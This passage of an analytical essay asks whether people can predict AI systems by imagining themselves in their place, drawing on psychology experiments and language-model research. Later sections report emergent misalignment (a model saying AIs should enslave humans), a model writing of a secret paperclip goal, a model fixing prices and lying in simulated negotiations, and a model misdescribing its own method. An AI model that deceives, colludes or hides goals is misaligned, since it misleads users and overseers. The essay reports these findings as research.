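Nicholas Epley and colleagues (2004) tested the idea that people predict others' views by starting from their own and adjusting too little. They proposed that people adjust in steps and stop at the first plausible answer, usually one still close to their own view. In line with this, participants took longer to say that someone else would see a thing differently than to say that the person would see it the same way. Their answers were more self-centred when they had to hurry and less so when they were paid for accuracy.

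A 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton shows how large the error can be. She asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs and predict how often a listener would name the song. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected listeners to succeed half the time, but listeners named only 3 songs out of 120.

Bodily states distort predictions in the same way. Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. About nine in ten of those who had just exercised thought thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger, compared with about six in ten of those who had not started yet.

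People make this mistake even about themselves. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to be delivered a week later, at a time of day when they would probably be hungry. Of those who were hungry when they chose, 78% picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. A person's mind is more like itself a week later than like anyone else's, so these errors can't come from a difference in design.

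### When projection is good statistics

The best-known bias of this kind is the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large sign that read "Eat at Joe's". Those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would agree, while those who refused estimated 33%.

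Both groups can't be right, but it doesn't follow that either was unreasonable. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that one's own choice is a piece of evidence about what people do. Suppose someone starts with no idea how many students would wear the sign, and counts every percentage as equally likely. After seeing k out of n people agree, the best estimate of the share who would agree is

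(k + 1) / (n + 2).

A student who has observed only their own decision has n = 1. The estimate is then 2/3 for someone who agreed and 1/3 for someone who refused, which is very close to what Ross's students said.

This defence is limited, however, because one's own choice should count for less as other evidence comes in. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement tested this in 1994 by telling participants that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same answer to a question. By the formula, a participant's own answer should then move the estimate by only 1/23, or about 4 percentage points, but participants still gave it too much weight, even when warned about the bias.

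How well projection works depends on how alike people are. If a fraction p of people react to something in one way and the rest in another, a person who assumes that a random stranger will react as they would is right with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

| Share of people with the more common reaction | Accuracy of projecting one's own reaction | Accuracy of always guessing the common reaction |
|---|---|---|
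| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% |

Projection, or predicting that others will react as you would, is nearly perfect when almost everyone reacts alike but no better than chance when people divide evenly. Predicting the most common reaction is always at least as accurate, and you don't have to resemble people to know what most of them do.

Projection can be more accurate than the table suggests when people have chosen each other. Spouses in a 1987 experiment by Stephen Hoch allowed for differences between them that mostly didn't exist, and would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately by giving their own answers.

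### Taking a perspective and asking for one

Across 25 experiments, *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) found that imagining oneself in another person's position had no consistent benefit for reading that person. Before running the experiments, the researchers described eight tests of reading other people to 336 volunteers, and about 68% said that this approach would improve the results.

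In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers. They identified emotions from faces, eyes or postures, told genuine smiles from fake ones, or tried to catch liars. Half of those in the main comparison were instructed to imagine being the person in the picture or video. They reported trying to do this, but overall they did slightly worse than people given no instruction, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Two other instructions are even more directly relevant to Yudkowsky's claim. Eyal and colleagues told some participants in one experiment to consult their own feelings when judging a face, and some in another to rely on intuition. Both groups were significantly less accurate than participants given no instruction.

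Imagining the other person's position did reduce egocentric errors in a task like the one with Sally's ball, where the experimenters had made the two points of view differ. This may be why the advice has such a good reputation. Moving away from one's own view helps when that view is wrong, but in ordinary life it is often right, and people don't reliably replace it with anything better.

The last experiment used 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how much the other would agree with 20 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits", on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used whatever method they liked, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and some spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

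| Method | Correlation with partner's real answers | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice of method | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining being the partner | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about every statement | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Someone choosing at random would get about three exactly right, so couples who had been together for ten years got roughly two more than chance. Asking people what they think unsurprisingly helps in predicting their answers, but couples who asked about only half of the statements did no better on the other half. People's confidence in their predictions was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

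These experiments tested only whether deliberately consulting oneself adds anything, and the people without instructions were presumably already doing some of it. The results therefore don't show that consulting oneself is useless. When people without instructions predicted a stranger's opinions on statements like these, the average correlation with the real answers was 0.07. The correlation was 0.33 when people in the same experiment predicted a partner's opinions. The design that all humans share can't explain this difference, because strangers and partners have it equally. Partners know each other better than strangers do, and their opinions are also more alike.

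### Autistic and non-autistic people

A better test of whether similarity makes people's predictions more accurate would compare people who live in the same society but whose minds work differently. Research on autism comes close to this. Clinicians diagnose autism partly by difficulties in social communication, which psychologists have often attributed to a weakness in mindreading. Milton (2012), in *On the Ontological Status of Autism*, argued that the difficulty is mutual, because non-autistic people also misread autistic people, often badly. Milton called this the "double empathy problem" and expected it to be worse the more two people's outlooks differ.

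This is Yudkowsky's fourth step applied within the human species. If that step is right, autistic people should read each other better than non-autistic people read them. Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson (2023) surveyed both groups for *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, and each group thought it was better at reading its own members.

Early experiments gave some support. In one, 72 adults passed a story along chains of eight people. Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost them faster. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people at three sites in Britain and the United States, in chains of six. This time the mixed chains did as well as the others. The data favoured a model that ignored the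 type of chain over one that included it, by about 8 to 1 for a fictional story and 125 to 1 for a factual passage.

Crompton and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of people in the new sample may have masked the effect. The larger study is much better evidence, but neither study tests prediction very directly, because a person can repeat a story accurately without having any idea what the listener is thinking. People in non-autistic chains did, however, report more rapport than people in mixed ones.

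Experiments on reading emotions and intentions test empathic prediction more directly. In 2016 Rosanna Edey and colleagues asked people to move two triangles around a screen to show, for example, one surprising the other. Non-autistic viewers understood the animations better when a non-autistic person had made them. Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, found the same in Britain but not in Japan, where people may rely less on movement to express what they feel.

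Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024), in *Do you feel me?*, had 81 people from the general population watch others describe emotional events and rate, moment by moment, how strongly the speaker was feeling. For happy stories, the viewers' ratings correlated 0.87 with the speaker's own when the speaker was not autistic and 0.78 when the speaker was. The gap was smaller for sad stories, and there was none for anger or fear. The study had only two speakers of each kind, so the gap might reflect those individuals. Even 0.78 is a high correlation, so viewers followed the autistic speakers' feelings fairly well.

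Non-autistic people's difficulty fits Milton's account, but it would also appear if autistic people's expressions were harder for anyone to read. Separating these explanations requires testing how well autistic people understand each other. Cheang and colleagues found that viewers with more autistic traits were no better at following the autistic speakers. In Edey's experiment, autistic viewers understood both kinds of animation about equally well. Researchers in Belgium have since run the most direct test, using Ickes's method. They filmed five pairs of strangers, each with one autistic and one non-autistic member, and asked 106 adults to guess 38 of the strangers' thoughts. The autistic viewers were no better at guessing autistic people's thoughts, and overall they were less accurate than the non-autistic viewers.

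A shared diagnosis is a crude measure of likeness, since two autistic people may have very little in common. Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, complain that researchers use Milton's term so variously that it is hard to derive a clear prediction from it. Bollen and van Grunsven, in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that the hypothesis is still an urgently needed alternative to mainstream autism research. But research on it has not yet produced good evidence that people read each other more accurately when they have similar kinds of minds.

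One of Milton's own observations suggests that accuracy comes from knowledge rather than likeness. He thinks many autistic people understand non-autistic society better than non-autistic people understand them, because they need to understand it to get by. If accuracy came from likeness alone, the misunderstanding should be equal on both sides.

### Mental imagery and other hidden differences

Two writers on LessWrong, the site that carries many of Yudkowsky's essays, objected that he had made humans sound too much alike. *Generalizing From One Example* (2009), by one of them, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, retells a nineteenth-century dispute about whether people literally see pictures in their minds or only talk as if they do. The scientist Francis Galton settled it by asking people to picture their breakfast table and describe the image. Some had images almost as vivid as sight, and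 about 3%, in Alexander's account, had none. People at both extremes had assumed everyone was like them and dismissed what the others said as a figure of speech.

Alexander used the term "typical mind fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that other people's minds work like one's own. Later research supports his example, which was that people differ in their ability to form mental images. When most people imagine a bright shape, their pupils shrink slightly, as they would in real light. Researchers reported in 2022 that this does not happen in people who say they have no mental images, so the difference goes beyond how people describe their experience.

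A commenter on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* had already raised a similar case. Perhaps 2% of people have great trouble recognising faces, but they learn to rely on other clues and rarely mention it. They may lack a working mechanism that nearly everyone else has without their friends ever noticing.

These cases show that people can be badly wrong about each other's inner lives for decades, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that people can predict each other's behaviour. Someone with no mental images can still describe their kitchen, find their way home and enjoy a novel. If this difference had regularly led to surprising behaviour, people would have noticed it without Galton's questionnaire.

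Kaj Sotala (2010), in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, drew on Cochran and Harpending's case for recent minor adaptations to argue that different populations probably have slightly different minds. Dog breeds suggest that minor changes can matter, since a border collie and a basset hound share nearly all their parts but behave very differently. The general point is sound, because two creatures can have the same parts set differently. But the evidence for inherited psychological differences between human populations is much weaker, so Alexander's objection is more useful to someone trying to predict a neighbour.

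### Questions that self-consultation answers well

Psychologists' tests understate how well people predict each other. Researchers choose questions on which people differ, such as opinions and tastes in art, because there would be no point in testing whether people can predict that a stranger will pull his hand off a hot stove. The correlation of 0.07 for strangers' opinions measures only how well people predict those differences. It leaves out everything that both strangers take for granted, which is what Yudkowsky was referring to when he wrote that people overlook what they have in common.

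Consulting one's own feelings works very well for questions such as which of two people will be more upset. In Kahneman and Tversky's story of the missed flights, 96% of people agreed about which man would be more upset. If people's actual feelings agree that closely, people who project their own onto a stranger will be right about 92% of the time. The method also works well for predicting what someone will infer from facts that both people know.

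Empathic prediction does poorly on amounts and preferences, such as how angry an insult will make someone or which film they would enjoy. It also fails when the two people know different things or are in different bodily states, unless the predictor notices the difference and corrects for it. In these cases it works better to ask the other person. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on accuracy, calls asking the most widely effective way to improve.

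It is hard to tell from how obvious a prediction feels whether it will hold for someone else. People are usually right that a burnt hand would hurt another person, but the tappers in Newton's experiment were wrong to expect their listeners to recognise the tune, which also felt obvious to them.

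## Does empathic prediction fail for today's AI systems?

Yudkowsky's argument originally concerned AIs that people would design piece by piece. To make today's language models, developers instead start with a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers. A computer adjusts these numbers until the network is good at predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly written by people. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the model further, mainly by rewarding answers they prefer, until it works as an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

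An AI made this way still does not have to share human mental machinery, so the fifth step of the argument is still true as worded. But Yudkowsky thought an AI was unlikely to have human motives because complex machinery does not arise unless something builds it, and pre-training may build some of it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A base model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. To continue such stories well, a model has to keep track of what each character believes and wants. A model might pick up human patterns of thought without human ancestry, just as a child adopted from abroad learns the local language without local ancestors.

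Whether people can predict such a model by imagining what they would do in its place depends on what they want to know. A user might correctly expect a chatbot to apologise for a mistake but be wrong about what caused the mistake or whether the chatbot will repeat it.

### What models say

*Centaur* (2024), by Marcel Binz and colleagues, describes a model meant to respond as people do. They built it by further training Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with about 60,000 participants. Given the transcript of an experiment so far, Centaur predicts what the participant will choose next. For people whose data it had not seen, it usually predicted better than the models psychologists had built for those particular experiments.

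In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) have since collected a larger set, Psych-201, with almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. When they tested Centaur on Psych-201 tasks unlike those in its training, its predictions were still better by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Training on human choices had therefore taught it something more general than the answers to particular experiments.

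Critics doubt that Centaur learned to think as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that matching human behaviour shows a model has the same mechanisms as people, and recommends examining the training data closely. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur a memory test in which people can usually repeat about seven digits. Centaur repeated up to 256. Anyone who had predicted its score by imagining taking the test themselves would have guessed far too low.

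Few people talk to Centaur, however. They talk to assistants, and the 2026 study found that turning a base model into an assistant makes it less like a person. For each response that a participant gave, Binz and colleagues calculated

−ln p,

where p is the probability the model had assigned to that response. A lower score means that the model expected what the person did. They compared base models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) with post-trained versions of the same models, and the base model won almost every time. On average, models trained to follow instructions did worse by 0.11 standard deviations, and models trained to reason step by step did worse by 0.14.

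The assistants' single most likely answer matched human responses less often than before, so they had not merely become more consistent than people by always giving the answer that most people give. The gap also grew over successive generations of Qwen, from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations, even though the base models were becoming better at predicting people. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar shift in prose. Given the same opening words, post-trained models write text that is further from ordinary human writing.

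These differences are still small, and some of them need not make a model harder to predict. The gap was among the largest in reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that developers reward correct answers, which trains away the biases that base models absorbed from people. A person who knows the correct answer can predict a model that gives it. We would expect this from Jane Heal's account of simulation, which restricts the method to thoughts that follow from one another for a reason. Self-consultation should go wrong where people are biased, because someone who is drawn to a fallacy and expects a chatbot to be drawn to it too will be mistaken more and more often.

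### Whose psychology they resemble

In a 2023 paper called *Which Humans?*, Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues examined which people's patterns language models may have learned. They gave OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on matters such as religion, family and trust, and compared the answers with those of people in 65 countries. The models' answers were closest to those of people in the United States and culturally similar countries, and the resemblance weakened as a country's cultural distance from the United States grew (the correlation was −0.70).

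An American who asks "what would I say?" should therefore predict such a model better than a Pakistani or an Ethiopian who does the same. That supports the fourth step of Yudkowsky's argument, that likeness makes the method work, in a case where the likeness isn't genetic. But the models that Atari and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and developers have since greatly changed the training text and the post-training.

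An obvious remedy is to describe a person in the prompt, which researchers often do in the hope that the model will answer as that person would. Binz and colleagues tried this with the real participants in Psych-201. Before each transcript, they added a short mock interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any available clinical diagnosis and questionnaire answers. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. It was no larger in studies of child development, where age is known to matter. Such descriptions may still bring a model's average answers closer to a population's, but they didn't help it predict individuals.

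### What models can do

People also have to judge what a model will be able to do, and they seem to judge it much as they would a person. If a new colleague solves a hard physics problem, we assume she can add. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of inference. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

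For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. This is sensible, since a correct answer about a television comedy is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. But when people did change their expectations, they could be badly wrong. For example, people who saw a model answer a question about Hume's moral philosophy became more confident that it could tell which of two people had done something clearly wrong, one who had stabbed somebody in the heart or one who had taken away his son's games for skipping school. Llama 2, a 2023 model, answered the Hume question correctly but got the stabbing question wrong.

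Such mistakes can make a better model worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who understands the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, so it will always be right. But if a user assumes that a model capable of hard calculus can do easy calculus, they will give the second model all three kinds of problem. If the three are equally common, it will be wrong a third of the time.

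To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a small language model on the survey answers to estimate what people would expect, then compared its estimates with what eight models could do. The scores run from zero to one.

| Model | User who relies on it when at least 50% sure | User who relies on it when at least 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
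| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched people's expectations best when the stakes were low and worst when they were high, because people trusted it on questions it got wrong. But the differences in the last column are tiny and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the reversal is weaker evidence than the individual failures. Current models also answer nearly all such questions correctly. The same thing could happen on harder tasks, but these figures don't show how often it does.

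Newer models still make mistakes that no competent person would make. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself. The researchers suspect that it has a strong tendency to answer "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. A person could predict the mistake from knowing about this tendency, but not from imagining being asked the question.

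### Emergent misalignment

The clearest case of people failing to foresee a model's behaviour comes from a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on about 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code and not mentioning the security holes. Afterwards the model gave disturbing answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, saying, for instance, that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

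Before the paper was published, AI researchers were shown a list of possible results that included the real ones and asked how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising. Because these researchers had spent years studying such systems, this is good evidence that even well-informed human intuitions about AI can fail.

But the result looks much less alien once explained. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give the response the model is being trained to give. Somebody who quietly puts security holes into other people's programs is probably malicious, and malicious people do other bad things. On this account, training on the code makes the model behave more like such a character in general. The explanation also fits a stranger case, in which training a model to use archaic bird names led it to say that the United States has 38 states,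 as it did in the late nineteenth century.

An explanation devised after a surprise is worth less than a successful prediction, but this one has further consequences that researchers can check. If the training examples keep the same code but have the user ask for it to be insecure, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, so the model should not turn malicious. When researchers tried this, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully by being praised for it and one who learns to act by playing a bully in a school play.

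Researchers at OpenAI also examined the altered GPT-4o's internal activity. They found a pattern that became stronger in the misaligned versions, and they could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by artificially strengthening or weakening it. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. This is better evidence than the behaviour alone because it connects the change to something the model had learned from text about people.

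Both readings of emergent misalignment are partly right. People who imagined how six thousand coding exercises would change them would not have expected to come out hating humanity, but they could have predicted better by asking what such code implies about its writer. Answering that question requires general knowledge of human character, and people can do it without resembling the model. In the terms of the mindreading debate, this method is closer to theory than to simulation.

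### Models as characters

The idea that a chatbot is playing a character is older than these experiments. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) distinguished the simulator (the underlying model and the procedure for generating text from it) from the characters it can produce. The simulator has learned from all kinds of human behaviour, so it can produce unpleasant characters as well as pleasant ones. In their view, nothing behind the characters uses them for its own ends, and the model has no "true authentic voice".

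They didn't think this made the characters harmless. If a system can email someone a threat, it makes little difference to the recipient whether the system was only playing a part.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, develop the idea into the "persona selection model". During pre-training, a model learns to produce many characters, and post-training selects and refines one, called the Assistant. They argue that it makes sense to reason about the Assistant's beliefs and wishes, as it does about Hamlet's, even if it makes no sense to attribute wishes to the network.

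Much of their evidence consists of humanlike behaviour that developers had no evident reason to train. A Claude model that Anthropic had put in charge of a vending machine promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced expressions of panic while playing Pokémon, and it tended to play worse when it did. In a 2001 footnote, Yudkowsky described a malfunction of this sort, in which an AI bursts into tears when somebody punches it.

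The characters in human writing include fictional AIs. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private train of thought in which it reminded itself not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued by writing that the goal was making paperclips. No developer would have rewarded that, but paperclips are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. A reader of that literature might have guessed this goal, but nobody could have guessed it by consulting their own desires. In a 2026 experiment, Tice and colleagues found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AIs to a model's pre-training text made the resulting assistant behave worse, while adding more descriptions of well-behaved AIs made it behave better.

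People who know the character may not be able to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar role. When researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated business and told it to maximise profits, it agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. People who knew Claude only as a polite assistant might not have expected this, though they might have if they had asked what an ambitious manager would do under the same instructions.

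The persona selection model is hard to test because Marks and colleagues can attribute unhumanlike behaviour to the underlying model's limitations. In their example, a character in a novel claims that water boils at 50°C, which may be the author's mistake and reveal nothing about the character. A model's strange errors in arithmetic might likewise be failed attempts to portray somebody competent. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but if it were applied to every strange action, no behaviour could count against the theory. Marks and colleagues do say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a coded message, would count against it.

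### What drives a model

A model's explanation of why it did something may be wrong. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimated the sum, while others computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

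Claude learned to add by practice and to explain addition from human explanations, and nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method. People often explain themselves wrongly too. The shoppers who preferred garments on the right gave other reasons for their choice. But their listeners know from their own experience what choosing clothes is like. A person who hears Claude's explanation has no such experience to draw on, and will recognise the explanation, picture the process it describes, and become more confident in a false belief about how Claude adds.

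Evidence about motives is harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give it. Heads meant a problem about dice, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The text stopped mid-message, just before the result, so the model was completing the user's words and not its own. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, it favoured whichever result led to the task Claude prefers, while the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

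Post-training had evidently changed more than the lines the model writes for the Assistant. One explanation is that the preference belongs to the whole system, not only to the character. A more mundane one is that the model has learned to steer any text away from harmful material.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of opinions about what lies behind the Assistant character. At one end, the model is a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster from horror fiction that wears the Assistant as a mask and has inscrutable goals of its own. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no goals. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters, for instance to keep users engaged, even if none of the characters has that aim.

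We can't tell from ordinary conversations which of these possibilities is right. A shoggoth that always stayed in character would produce the same text as an operating system, so people's success in predicting Claude's replies from its character is about equally probable on both views. Behaviour outside ordinary conversations is more informative. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file instead of writing a poem. They take this as evidence against the strongest versions of the shoggoth view, since no hidden agent with stable goals appeared when the Assistant was absent. But such an agent would have little reason to reveal itself while continuing a file about cats.

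### The actress and her part

In his 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky responded to the claim that models trained on human writing will be like humans. He pointed out that a model in training has to predict which errors people will make. An actress who knew someone well enough could play that person, mistakes included, without being prone to those mistakes herself. He and Soares made the same argument in their 2025 book, using the example of an actor who learns to imitate drunks without getting drunk.

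Yudkowsky also argued that predicting people is harder than being a person. For example, a document on the internet might list large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer could pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that sees the product first would have to factorise it to predict the primes. Similarly, a writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict in a fixed number of steps. Because the task is different from being human, and harder, Yudkowsky thought it would be surprising if a model solved it by thinking as humans do.

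The argument refutes the claim that a model trained on human text must think like a human or can't become more intelligent than one. It is weaker as an account of what the models are like. One commenter complained that the title describes the models, while the reasoning concerns only their training task. An actress can play a drunk without being drunk, but some actors do work themselves into the feelings of a part, and the quality of the performance doesn't show which kind of actor gave it.

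Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that models would probably think in ways very unlike humans. He added that the prediction task leaves open the important question of whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say, or *via* predicting it. Suppose a model has to continue a mathematician's proof. It might find the next step by its own method and then consider how a mathematician would phrase it. Or it might find the step only by predicting, line by line, what a mathematician would write. In the second case, its reasoning would proceed in human steps, whatever its internal mechanisms.

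Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect something like the second case for motives. Pre-training has already taught the model to produce characters who pursue goals. A helpful assistant is a fairly ordinary character, so post-training can more easily adapt one of these than build a new goal-seeking mechanism from nothing. They compare this to the evolution of wings, flippers and hands from the same set of bones. Experiments on the internal activity of networks partly support their argument. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control character traits, and related research has traced the contrast between the Assistant and other characters to a pattern that existed before post-training.

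This answer depends on how models are trained, and training is changing. Programs that learned chess and Go with no human examples became extremely good at pursuing a goal, and nobody supposes that they did so by adopting a human character. The more developers train language models by rewarding success at long tasks, the more such mechanisms could develop. Marks and colleagues concede this, though they had not noticed the idea of characters becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal. The widening gap that Binz and colleagues found suggests some movement away from human patterns, but the gap is in responses to psychology experiments, which reveal little about motives.

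Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with AIs far more capable than today's. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online material for their book, they argue that such an AI could do without feelings that are useful to humans. Humans investigate strange things partly because they enjoy it. An AI could instead estimate how valuable a piece of information is likely to be, including the chance of an unforeseeable benefit, and investigate whenever that value justifies the effort. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models might come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as humans did, but they think an AI with a drive like curiosity might well replace it with this more efficient calculation.

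In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares do not base their case on evidence. The three have an interest in the question because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. But their objection has some force. If humanlike behaviour in present models can always be explained as an actress's performance, no amount of it will count against the theory. What researchers find inside the models still could, though Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly say that nobody has yet examined a superintelligent AI.

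Joe Carlsmith accepts that alien motives are a real concern but thinks they matter less than Yudkowsky and Soares believe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he argues that developers don't need to build an AI whose long-term goals people would be happy to see it pursue to the utmost. Even slightly flawed human motives could be disastrous in such an AI. He thinks developers can aim for something more modest in the less powerful systems that might help with safety research. Those systems could have rather strange motives without being dangerous, provided that people can predict what they will do when it matters. Developers would have to make those predictions by testing the systems, not by imagining what they themselves would do.

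## Does convergent evolution narrow the range of likely minds?

An AI might resemble humans because it learned from human writing, or because any capable mind has to resemble them. In convergent evolution, separate lineages evolve similar traits that their common ancestor lacked. Dolphins descend from land mammals, yet they are shaped much like sharks because few shapes allow a large animal to swim fast. If there are also few good ways to think, an engineered mind could resemble a human one without any shared ancestry.

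### Possible minds and likely minds

In 2006 Yudkowsky asked readers to picture mind design space as a map, with all humans in a tiny circle in one corner. He wrote that this enormous space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning".

In a 1984 paper, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, the British philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed that researchers explore this space and find out how it is organised. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, explains that it includes animals, extraterrestrials, intelligent creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. In a later paper, *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman stressed the need to also study "niches", the sets of requirements that different sorts of minds meet.

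The space of possible minds is almost certainly vast. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as software and concludes that there are infinitely many. Yudkowsky (2008) considered only minds that can be described in a trillion bits. That still allows about 2 to the power of a trillion minds, so a claim that *all* minds do something has that many chances to be false. This is a good argument against the claim that intelligent beings must be kind.

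But the number of possible minds doesn't tell us which ones are likely. For that, we need to know what process produces them. Suppose a machine writes programs by tossing a coin for each bit. It produces any particular program of L bits with probability

2⁻ᴸ,

so a program that is 20 bits longer than another is about a million times less likely to appear. Other processes have other biases. Natural selection retains designs that reproduce, and AI companies retain designs that customers will pay for. Under MinibearRex's 2012 repost of Yudkowsky's essay on mind design space, a commenter made a similar distinction between all possible AIs and the ones that people could practically invent in the near future.

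Yudkowsky argued that human motives would not appear in an AI by accident. They might still appear through convergence. If certain mental machinery is the best solution to a common problem, a process that rewards solving that problem may build it again.

### Crows, apes and octopuses

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris made the best-known case for convergence in his 2003 book *Life's Solution*. He collected many examples, such as the camera-like eye, which vertebrates and octopuses evolved separately. He argued that workable designs are so rare that evolution keeps arriving at the same ones, and that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

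In 2004 the psychologists Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton made a similar argument about crows and apes. They credited both groups with causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and planning, although their brains look very different. In one of their earlier experiments, scrub jays hid food while another jay watched. After the watcher had gone, only jays that had themselves stolen food from other birds moved their food to new places. These jays seemed to use their own experience as thieves to predict what the watcher might do, which would be a form of empathic prediction. Other researchers think stress could explain much of this behaviour.

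Birds and mammals could be clever in similar ways because they inherited complex brain circuits from their last common ancestor, a lizard-like creature that lived 320 million years ago. Alternatively, each group might have evolved its own. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes the long debate about this. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told the magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

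Two teams published evidence for separate evolution in 2025. One team, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, compared brain circuits in chicks, geckos and mice in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025). The pallium is the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. The circuits do equivalent jobs in all three animals, but their neurons form at different times and in different parts of the embryo. Neurons that inhibit others develop in a similar way across the three species, whereas most of the neurons that excite others have diversified. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who worked on the study, compared the result to the wings of birds and bats.

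The other team, led by Bastienne Zaremba, found that neurons from different regions of a bird's embryonic brain can mature into the same type. Zaremba told Quanta Magazine that different types of cells can form the same circuits.

These results weaken the idea that minds can work alike only if they inherit the same plan. But Rueda-Alaña's team studied sensory circuits, so the evidence for convergence in planning is still mostly behavioural. Birds and mammals also inherited many of the same parts, including inhibitory neurons, even if their circuits evolved separately.

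Octopuses are a harder test because their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably something like a small worm. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms. It can learn to open a jar or find its way through a maze, so these abilities do not require a brain built like ours.

### Minsky's counting machines

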